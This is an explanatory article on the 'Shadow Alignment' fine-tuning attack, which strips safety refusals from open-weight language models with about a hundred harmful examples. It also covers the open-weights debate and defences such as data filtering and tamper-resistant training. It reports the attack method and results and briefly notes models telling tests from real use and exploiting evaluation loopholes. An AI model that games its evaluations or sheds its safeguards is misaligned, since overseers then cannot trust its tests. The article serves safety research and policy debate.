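# Xianjun Yang's "Shadow Alignment" and the debate over releasing model weights

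## Xianjun Yang and what the 2023 paper found

Xianjun Yang is an artificial intelligence researcher and joint first author of "Shadow Alignment", an October 2023 paper on the safety of language models that anyone can download. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. Yang and six co-authors found that a little further training, on about a hundred examples, made eight of these models answer nearly every forbidden question put to them, with very little loss of general ability. The finding bears on the dispute over whether companies should publish models in a form that anyone can alter, given that nobody can recall the copies afterwards. That dispute has grown as the models have become more powerful.

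Yang took a degree in energy and power engineering at Tsinghua University and began a doctorate in fluid mechanics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2020. Yang quit the following year after learning, as Yang puts it, that artificial general intelligence was coming. Yang then began a doctorate in computer science at the same university, with no background in the field, under Linda Petzold, William Yang Wang and Stephen Wilson. After finishing it in November 2024, Yang spent a year as a research scientist at Meta and joined Reflection AI in February 2026. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024, according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. The company publishes models of the kind the 2023 paper attacked. Yang's later safety work, on outside testing of AI systems and on checking models' reasoning, earned oral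 presentations at two leading conferences, ICML in 2024 and ICLR in 2026.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It produces a reply by repeating that step. The learned numbers inside the function, called weights, determine how it behaves. During the main training run, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions across an enormous quantity of text. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming comes from this stage.

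The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may write more questions. Developers therefore train it again, on examples of instructions with good replies and on human judgements of which replies are better. They also teach it to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can modify those weights can change it.

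Whether outsiders can do so depends on how a company distributes its model. Forlini explains that the best-known developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have mostly kept their models on computers they control, so customers send in text and receive a reply. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, define an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples they choose.

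Fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a general model to law, healthcare or education without paying for the main training run. A hospital can use it to teach a model medical vocabulary, and someone else can use much the same procedure, with different examples, to teach a model to stop refusing requests. In 2023, it was unclear how many examples that would take.

### The experiment

Yang, Xiao Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this in *Shadow Alignment*. Xiao Wang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, was an equal first author with Yang. Two of Yang's advisers, Petzold and William Yang Wang, also took part, as did researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had developed one of the models under attack. The paper later appeared at an ICLR 2024 workshop on secure and trustworthy language models.

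The authors targeted safety-trained models rather than base models for two reasons. First, a base model is poor at holding a conversation or following instructions, so it is of little use to a person with bad intentions, whereas a chat model has already learned to be helpful and needs only to lose its refusals. Second, breaking a model that had never learned to refuse would not have shown whether existing safeguards hold.

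Yang and colleagues used existing language models to generate questions and answers in the categories of use that OpenAI's usage policy forbade. They then fine-tuned each target model on a hundred of these pairs, each consisting of one question and one answer in English. The targets were eight models from five organisations, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters (a parameter here is one weight).

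Yang and colleagues tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. The best feature of the design is that none of the fine-tuning examples came from these three categories. A model that had only learned to answer questions on the subjects it was fine-tuned on would still refuse these, so answering them would show that fine-tuning had weakened its refusals more generally.

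The main measure was the violation rate, the share of forbidden test questions that a model answers. Because a model sometimes opens with a refusal and then answers anyway, the researchers sorted the replies by rule and read the remaining ones themselves. They averaged the results over three runs. They also tested each model before and after fine-tuning on six standard benchmarks covering factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several languages, reading comprehension and common sense.

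| Model | Developer | Violation rate before (%) | Violation rate after (%) | Ability average before | Ability average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Meta | 0.0 | 98.5 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Meta | 0.0 | 99.5 | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | 25.5 | 99.0 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B Chat | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 14.0 | 99.0 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
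| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | Baichuan | 18.0 | 98.0 | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | Baichuan | 19.0 | 99.5 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Large Model Systems Organization | 18.0 | 99.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | Large Model Systems Organization | 8.0 | 98.5 | 55.1 | 55.0 |

### What changed and what did not

Before fine-tuning, the eight models answered between none and about a quarter of the forbidden questions. Afterwards, all of them answered at least 98 per cent. The differences between models after fine-tuning mean little, since the gap between 98 and 99.5 per cent on a 200-question test is three questions. The two Llama models show the effect of fine-tuning most clearly, because they had refused every forbidden question beforehand, while the other six had already answered some.

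Yang and colleagues also used the larger Llama model for a second experiment, in which they varied the number of examples. The violation rate was 0 with no examples, 93 per cent with 50, 99.5 per cent with 100, and 100 per cent with 500 or 2,000. The model, which at first refused all 200 test questions, answered about 186 of them after 50 examples and about 199 after 100.

"Shadow Alignment" compares those hundred examples with the roughly 100,000 that, by its count, went into the model's safety training. The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because safety training has to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and to stay useful on the harmless ones. Undoing it only requires getting the model to answer harmful requests as it already answers ordinary questions.

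"Shadow Alignment" also cites earlier work that gives a reason to expect such an imbalance. In that work, a thousand examples were enough to turn a base model into one that follows instructions. The proposed explanation is that a model gains its knowledge in the main training run and later training triggers its use. If that is right, safety training changes when a model uses its knowledge but does not remove it. Nathan Lambert made a related argument in a commentary from the time, Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*. He wrote that developers use thousands of times less computing power for safety training than for the main run, and that while this remains so, others will probably be able to undo the result. Neither argument demonstrates the mechanism, and Yang's experiment measured only what the models did, not their internal workings.

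The ability tests are part of the finding because an attack that wrecked the model would matter much less. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.8 on the six tests before fine-tuning and 55.1 after. Across all eight models, four averages rose slightly and four fell. Yang and coauthors suggest that the gains, mostly in reasoning and reading comprehension, came from abilities that safety training had held back. That is possible, but they did not test it, and they reported no margins of error for the scores.

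The averages hide a fairly consistent drop in mathematics scores. The larger Llama model fell from 43.1 to 40.6, and six of the other seven models fell by between 0.4 and 3 points. Falcon was the exception, but it scored below 5 both before and after the attack. A user would be unlikely to notice losses this small, and on four collections of everyday instructions, neither an automatic scorer nor GPT-4, acting as judge, found an obvious difference between the original and altered models.

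Two human annotators then judged 76 per cent of the altered Llama model's answers extremely harmful, 18 per cent very harmful, 4 per cent moderately harmful and 2 per cent a little harmful.

The change also carried over to longer conversations, although each training example had only one question and one answer. When annotators continued the conversation for 30 test questions, the model still gave unsafe replies at the second turn in 28 of them. The rate fell slightly at the third and fourth turns, and the annotators stopped there because the model could not process a longer text. Yang and the co-authors guess that the original developers had already taught the model to hold a conversation, and that fine-tuning on single exchanges changed its behavior throughout.

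Language made little difference either. The authors translated the 200 questions by machine and put them to two of the models, which had seen no Chinese or French during the attack:

| Model | Chinese, before (%) | Chinese, after (%) | French, before (%) | French, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 19.5 | 98.5 | 19.0 | 92.5 |
| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | 7.0 | 88.0 | 17.5 | 97.0 |

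Before shadow alignment, Llama, from an American company, refused every forbidden question in English but answered almost a fifth of them in Chinese and French. Baichuan, from a Chinese company, refused more reliably in Chinese than in English, where it answered 19 per cent of the questions. In this small sample, refusals carried over between languages less well than the loss of refusals did.

These "before" figures come from the paper's table. In the text, Yang and colleagues give the original rates for Chinese and French as 19.0 and 17.5 per cent, but in the table those are the French results for Llama and Baichuan. Someone most likely read down a column instead of across a row. The table also wrongly lists Llama's rise in French, from 19.0 to 92.5 per cent, as 1.9 times, when it is nearly five times. Neither error affects the conclusion, because every version of the starting rate is below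 20 per cent and every final rate is at least 88. The errors suggest that nobody checked the paper very closely before its release.

### Weak points in the evidence

Yang's team drew the test questions from its own collection. Holding back three categories kept the test subjects out of the training data, but the same process generated both sets of questions, so they presumably resemble each other in length and phrasing. A model could learn to answer short, blunt, machine-written questions and still refuse requests that real people would make. Results on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that other researchers built to measure hateful language, are some evidence against this worry. Toxicity rose in all five models the team tested, and by a factor of 30 in the larger Llama model. That multiple depends heavily on how close to zero the model started, so the direction of the change is more informative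 than its size.

The harm ratings, including the figure of 76 per cent "extreme harm", rest on the impressions of two annotators, who had earlier scored the quality of the training data. The paper does not report how often they agreed or any expertise they had in crime or malware. An automatic measure indicated much less harm. When the authors varied the number of categories covered by the hundred examples from two to ten, the harmfulness score of the Llama model's answers went from 0.0138 to 0.0153. If that score comes from the OpenAI content filter used elsewhere in the paper, its scale runs from 0 to 1, and the filter detected almost no harm. The human and automatic results conflict less than they seem to, because the filter's main categories were hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and calmly worded advice on breaking the law could score close to zero.

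A more basic limit is that the violation rate measures only whether a model answered, regardless of the answer's quality. A vague or mistaken reply to a question about malware counts as a violation, just as a working program would. The study did not test whether the answers would have helped a person do anything, or whether that person could have found the same material with a search engine. The larger Llama model scored about 55 per cent on the test of factual knowledge both before and after fine-tuning, so many of its confident answers on technical subjects were probably wrong. The experiment establishes that the models stopped refusing, but provides little evidence of how dangerous that made them.

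Yang and colleagues describe their fine-tuning data as "100 malicious examples", which also needs qualifying. OpenAI's list of forbidden uses included both plainly harmful uses and ones prohibited for reasons of professional liability, and the ten categories available for fine-tuning included legal, financial and health advice. Some of the questions in those three categories are ones that people ask a solicitor, a bank or a doctor every day, about a landlord's rights, savings and inflation, or long-term pain. If the hundred examples were spread evenly over the ten categories, about thirty came from these three, but the paper does not give the actual division.

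This weakens the claim as worded but, if anything, makes the finding more worrying, because fewer than a hundred truly harmful examples may have been enough to make the models answer questions about crime, hate speech and malware. It would also make such an attack harder to spot from the training data alone, at least for a company that screens the data its customers submit for fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also tested no model above 13 billion parameters, because they lacked the hardware for the largest Llama 2 model, which is itself modest by current standards. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, released a day earlier in October 2026, has 816 billion, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. The figures of 98 per cent and above come from small models with 2023 safety training and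 may not hold for current models, which would need fresh tests. The general conclusion still has support. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, still hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome.

One day after the paper came out, a separate team, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), released *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which reported a very similar finding reached by different methods. It drew more attention. In Interconnects, Lambert guessed that this was because Yang's team had published no benchmark for others to use and no results for OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Yang's team later added results for that service. The abstract they presented at the 2024 workshop covers nine models from six organisations, and the new one is ChatGPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI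 has never published. Keeping the weights private had not been enough to protect the model once OpenAI let customers fine-tune it, so the finding is hard to treat as a verdict on open release alone. Yang and colleagues themselves supported open release.

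## What Yang and others concluded about releasing weights

"We advocate open-sourcing LLMs" (large language models), Yang and colleagues wrote in the conclusion of "Shadow Alignment". They argued first that published weights let people adapt a model they could never have afforded to train. The researchers had benefited from this access themselves, since they could attack eight models because they could download all eight. They hoped further work on open models would explain why an attack in English also removed refusals in Chinese and French. They thought people should respond to the weakness by repairing open models while continuing to publish them.

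They suggested that developers could filter harmful text out of the training data, design safeguards that are harder to train away, or build "self-destructing" models, which would stop working if anyone trained them for harmful purposes. Yang's team tested none of these ideas, so their support for open release rested partly on the hope that somebody would find a defence. Seven authors took that position jointly in 2023, and Yang's present job at a company that publishes weights is poor evidence of what Yang thinks now.

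### Publishing a flaw without a fix

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues admitted that describing the attack carried "a notable risk" of misuse, but they judged secrecy to be worse. They reasoned that people with bad intentions might discover the technique themselves, or perhaps already had, and could use it while everyone else kept trusting safeguards that didn't work. Open discussion would at least prompt work on prevention.

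Computer security researchers reason similarly when they publish a flaw so that the software's maker will fix it. But Meta could not repair the copies of Llama 2 already on other people's machines, so a warning could help only with future models, while the attack worked immediately on existing ones.

Some people who had noticed the same weakness thought nobody should publicise it. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish described a similar attack online in the same month as Yang's paper. One reader replied that they had seen the problem in their own projects but kept quiet because they had no solution, and that it was wrong to publicise a safety flaw without one. Another reader's team planned to take its results privately to politicians. One of the three answered that somebody first had to state clearly that safety training did not survive such attacks, and that they had asked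 a good number of people beforehand whether publishing would add to the danger.

The objection is weak against publishing the finding itself, because several groups reached it independently within weeks and one group's silence would not have kept it secret for long. It is stronger against publishing the details. Yang and colleagues described their data and training set-up fully enough for others to repeat the experiment. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish withheld their dataset and exact method, reasoning that the basic idea, the cost and the results would convince people. Those were probably enough for a warning, although researchers who want to build a defence need a realistic attack to test it against.

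The ethics statement then uses the case for disclosing the flaw to support releasing the models: "So, we advocate open-sourcing LLMs and aim to make them safer." The second position doesn't follow from the first. Someone can want the public to know about a defect and still want the manufacturer to stop shipping the product, which is roughly what Lermen and his co-authors believed.

### The case for holding weights back

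Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish worked with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was too large for the hardware available to Yang's team. For less than $200, they produced a version that refused only 3 of the 783 harmful requests in a test they wrote themselves, while the original refused 618. It scored no worse than the original on two standard tests of ability. Their result was much the same as Yang's, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that Meta had to limit who received its models because it could not control how a model would behave once published, and they asked the company to reconsider its policy.

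Their argument depends heavily on future developments. Nobody can recall published weights, so a safeguard would have to withstand every technique invented later as well as those known at release. Models also improve, so while a 2023 model's refusals mostly held back offensive text and poor advice, a later model's might hold back competent help with a biological weapon. The three authors accepted that open weights bring real benefits, above all for safety research, but still expected future releases to do more harm than good. They did not claim that their own altered model was very dangerous, because other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that seldom refused anything.

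Less than a week before Yang's paper, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued for a more conditional version of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They wrote that some future models would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially", but might become safe to release later, as society got better at coping with them. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks.

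Seger and colleagues doubted that highly capable models would repeat the good record of open-source software, which supporters of open models often cite, and much of their case concerns this comparison. Publishing code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws and others can fix them. Researchers need a lot of time and money to study a flaw in a model, and often find no simple fix. If the developer does issue a better version, nobody has to install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason not to. An attacker can also disable the safeguards and train the model in new dangerous skills.

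As alternatives, they proposed publishing in stages, giving researchers and auditors deeper access under agreed conditions, and giving the public a say in how companies develop AI. They acknowledged that these have shortcomings too. Supervised access can replace much of the outside scrutiny that open weights allow. It is less able to replace the independence they give, since a hospital that needs a company's permission does not have a copy it can run on its own computers for as long as it likes.

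### The same weakness in a closed model

Proposals to restrict weights assume that the owners of closed models can keep safeguards in place. Qi and colleagues, who also tested a Llama 2 model, complicated that assumption by fine-tuning the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. For less than 20 cents, they produced a version that would respond to nearly any harmful instruction. They obtained a similar result with data that contained nothing openly harmful, so OpenAI could not have relied on screening customers' uploads.

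They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened the refusals of both models, though by less. They suggested that a model may lose part of its safety training as it learns something new, or that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Their example is a company that adapts a model to tutor high-school students and trusts the original safety training without checking whether it survived. The company means no harm, and a rule about who may download weights would not prevent the loss of safety training.

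A company that keeps its weights private still has more ways to respond to a problem. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI could then change the service, test customised models before customers used them or stop offering fine-tuning. Meta could do none of this for a model it had already released. The practical advantage of private weights therefore depends on how willing the owner is to act.

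### Refusals as protection for the company

Nathan Lambert thought these papers nearly refuted the argument that companies must build safety into the weights they publish. In Interconnects, he called this "a hollow approach protecting only liability rather than malicious use". He still wanted companies to keep publishing weights, and thought Meta should keep training its models to refuse.

Lambert reasoned that a company should answer for harmful content when it serves that content to someone. Meta therefore needs refusals in its own products and in the versions of Llama that large cloud providers offer under agreements with it. If an outsider trains the refusals away, Meta neither endorses nor runs the altered model, and responsibility should pass to whoever does. Someone still has to provide the computers for that model and bring it to people's attention, and Lambert thought this was the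 step that mattered. By this reasoning, Llama 2's safety training had succeeded even though a hundred examples could undo it, because its purpose was to make Meta's products acceptable. He thought OpenAI was in more trouble because it trains the customised model, hosts it and charges for it, so responsibility never passes to the customer.

Lambert was arguing for where liability should end, and he cited no law to show that it does end there. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes. Lambert's position also depends on the models being fairly harmless. He wrote that developers would lack a good reason to build strong defences until someone had shown that a specific capability was a real risk. That view was defensible for the models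 of 2023. But if a model could help a novice shut down a hospital's computers, deciding who was liable afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

### Release in stages

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops models and publishes their weights. They describe the benefits of openness at length, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research, private use on local machines and less concentration of power. They also accept the October 2023 finding as a starting point. It matters to them because, they write, safety training is the only protection that still applies after release.

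They therefore conclude that a developer should test a model by judging the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, regardless of how the original responds to forbidden questions. It follows that an open model becomes too dangerous to release at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They grant that few people have the hardware and skill to fine-tune the largest models, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

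The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | The developer's judgement | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if others deliberately alter the model | The developer publishes them, with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further precautions | The developer restricts access or releases in stages, for example to vetted researchers first |
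| Red | The model crosses a set limit, for example on cyberattacks or biological threats | The developer suspends or postpones release |

A model's zone depends partly on the society that receives it. If software companies repair flaws faster, or firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, a model of the same ability becomes less dangerous to publish. This is sensible, but it makes the zones hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, and they expect people with different tolerances for risk to judge the same model differently, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and disagree about whether to publish.

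Their worked example is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. When the company announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so only the speed can have surprised the company.

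In the company's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Two leading American models of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.8 and 83.6. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4 but below the American models' 78.0 and 76.5.

Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and the weights came last. The early stages were less strict than this suggests, because Lambert noted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* on the day of the announcement that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. Z.ai did clearly delay the weights, which it published on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

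The licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. That requirement does not apply to a small group with bad intentions. The model card has since shown about 410,000 downloads in one month. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

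The best argument for the delay is that defenders can use the time. On a disclosure site it opened that day, Z.ai reported more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Once a program's maintainers have fixed a flaw, an attacker cannot use it, even with a model whose refusals have been completely removed. Open weights had already helped Hugging Face, the platform where Z.ai publishes its models. It used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after leading American models had refused to assist.

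However, two weeks is a short time to repair that much software, and the delay does not make the safeguards more durable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports his warning but adds that early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be smaller than feared. Neither company is neutral, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Z.ai helped write the framework that presents Z.ai's own release as an example to follow.

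Staged release also relies on the tests that come before publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A company that discovers such a mistake after release can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

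### What became of the 2023 paper

The weakness that Yang's team reported is now a premise of such policy documents, but other papers often get the credit. Tse and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues for the small number of examples needed and for the damage that harmless data can do. Yang's team had not tested harmless data, but its paper would have supported the first point equally well. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cited "Shadow Alignment" and described its results as similar to their own, but the two teams had worked at the same time without knowing of each other, so the citation shows recognition more than influence. Several papers had made the same point in one month, so later authors could cite whichever they knew best, and Yang's had drawn less attention from the start.

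### Where the views part

None of these authors disputes that a little further training could remove refusals from the models released in 2023. They disagree, first, about whether anyone can build a safeguard that survives such training. Yang and colleagues hoped so, and supported open release partly for that reason. Lermen and his co-authors thought it unwise to publish powerful models while relying on a defence that did not exist. Lambert wrote that building safety into the main training run without making a model less helpful would be about ten times more astonishing than another successful attack.

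They also disagree about how much more harm people can do with a model that no longer refuses requests than they already can with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. If the difference is small, Lambert's advice to publish holds even when every safeguard fails, but a two-week delay is hardly enough precaution if the difference is large.

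## Whether safeguards can survive further training

Yang's team found that a hundred examples could remove a model's refusals, but not why so few were enough. The best-tested explanation comes from a group led by Xiangyu Qi, who had also led the similar study of October 2023. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer and leaves the rest almost as it was.

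### Why a hundred examples are enough

Language models' refusals nearly always open with the same few tokens (words or parts of words). Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

Even a base model usually continues with a refusal when its answer begins like one. Without such an opening, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

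This gives safety training a shortcut. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product of two factors:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training makes a model very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, the probability of the complete answer is also close to zero, even if the model would still be likely to finish one it had begun. The model then passes an ordinary safety test, although training has hardly changed its probability of continuing. The usual training methods do little to discourage this. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then break off. When developers score a model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful continuation that they would penalize.

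To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on the same harmful answers. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as the predictions differ more. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue. The results were harmful 42.1 per cent of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57.0 per cent when they supplied forty.

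They then ran a fine-tuning attack much like Yang's, with a hundred harmful examples, and tracked its effect at each step (a single adjustment of the weights). The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The model's predictions changed most at the opening tokens, where safety training had also changed them most.

The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which they repeated the attack under a rule that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones. The rate of harmful answers was only 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the rule. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose such a rule on its customers, but someone with their own copy of the weights would leave it out.

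Shallowness doesn't explain everything, because deeper safety training didn't fully solve the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then worked only 2.8 per cent of the time, and the model lost little of its usefulness. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid the safety training, although in several cases less completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole answer. The gain it explains is also in resisting answers that someone else has begun, which is easier than resisting retraining.

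*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more and more clearly as the answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing the harmful answer. The shallow part may be the connection between that signal and the words the model writes. Yang's results in other languages are also puzzling, because refusals in Chinese and French open with different tokens from English ones. Fine-tuning in English must therefore have changed something that the languages share.

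### Filtering the training data

Of the three remedies Yang and colleagues suggested, the first, filtering harmful text out of the training data, has fared best. Fine-tuning can quickly revive knowledge a model already has, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They removed biology that could bear on biological weapons. A program first searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A small classifier then rejected the flagged documents that it rated as too close to the subject. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The stricter version skipped the classifier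 and removed every flagged document, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. That must have included a good deal of harmless science, and O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to remove too much.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. On the standard set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, where guessing should score 25. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

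O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after the main training run can withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

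The 10,000 steps are not directly comparable with the six that were enough for Llama 2, because the six restored the model's willingness to answer, while the 10,000 were an attempt to teach a subject. Ten thousand steps is also not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The research dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

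A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text can read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply when the answer is in one abstract, but it is less reassuring when the work requires finding and combining many sources. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in the subject would do better at such work than one that was not, just as human experts do better than novices. Nobody has tested this directly in large models.

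Filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies, which is its most serious limit for Yang's finding. A model needs many specific facts to help with virology but very few to be abusive. Filtering out toxic text has not consistently made models harder to retrain for harm. Casper and colleagues add that filtering may also fail for narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. They also say nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate attacking computers from defending them, because the two use much the same skills. A filtered model might therefore answer nearly all of Yang's test questions after fine-tuning, as Llama 2 did, and still be safer because its answers would contain less information on the subjects that matter most.

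### Training against simulated attacks

The second suggestion was to develop safeguards that make shadow alignment difficult, for instance through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they are still training it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, turned this into a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. In simplified notation, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

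λ₁ · E[ H( a(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer will publish |
| a | A simulated attack, drawn at random from a collection, that fine-tunes the model for harm |
| a(θ) | The weights after that attack |
| H | A score that is high if the attacked model predicts harmful text confidently, and low if it is close to guessing |
| E | The average over the simulated attacks |
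| R | A score that rises as the model loses ordinary ability |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Numbers that set how much each aim counts |

The problem has two levels. On the inner level, an attacker starts from the released weights θ and fine-tunes the model to get better at producing harmful material. On the outer level, the developer chooses θ expecting this attack. The developer's objective also needs a term for keeping the model useful, because overwriting the weights with noise would make any model safe.

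How long a model resists an attack depends heavily on the objective used to train its safeguards. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way resisted only the first few steps of an attack. When they rewarded uncertainty about harmful text instead, the model eventually learned to resist the whole simulated attack.

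They applied the method to Llama 3 8B and then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on it, most of them much longer than the simulated ones. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25:

| Restricted subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
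| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The best-known rival method, called RMU, also brought the biosecurity score down to about 31 per cent, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9. TAR was clearly an improvement, but it reduced the model's general knowledge score by more than ten points on average, while Yang's attack had barely reduced Llama 2's. An average over many attacks also overstates the strength of a defence, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varied against some kinds of attack they had not simulated.

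TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, which Yang had attacked. After fine-tuning, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded in 63.9 per cent of cases with TAR and 72.5 per cent with ordinary safety training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

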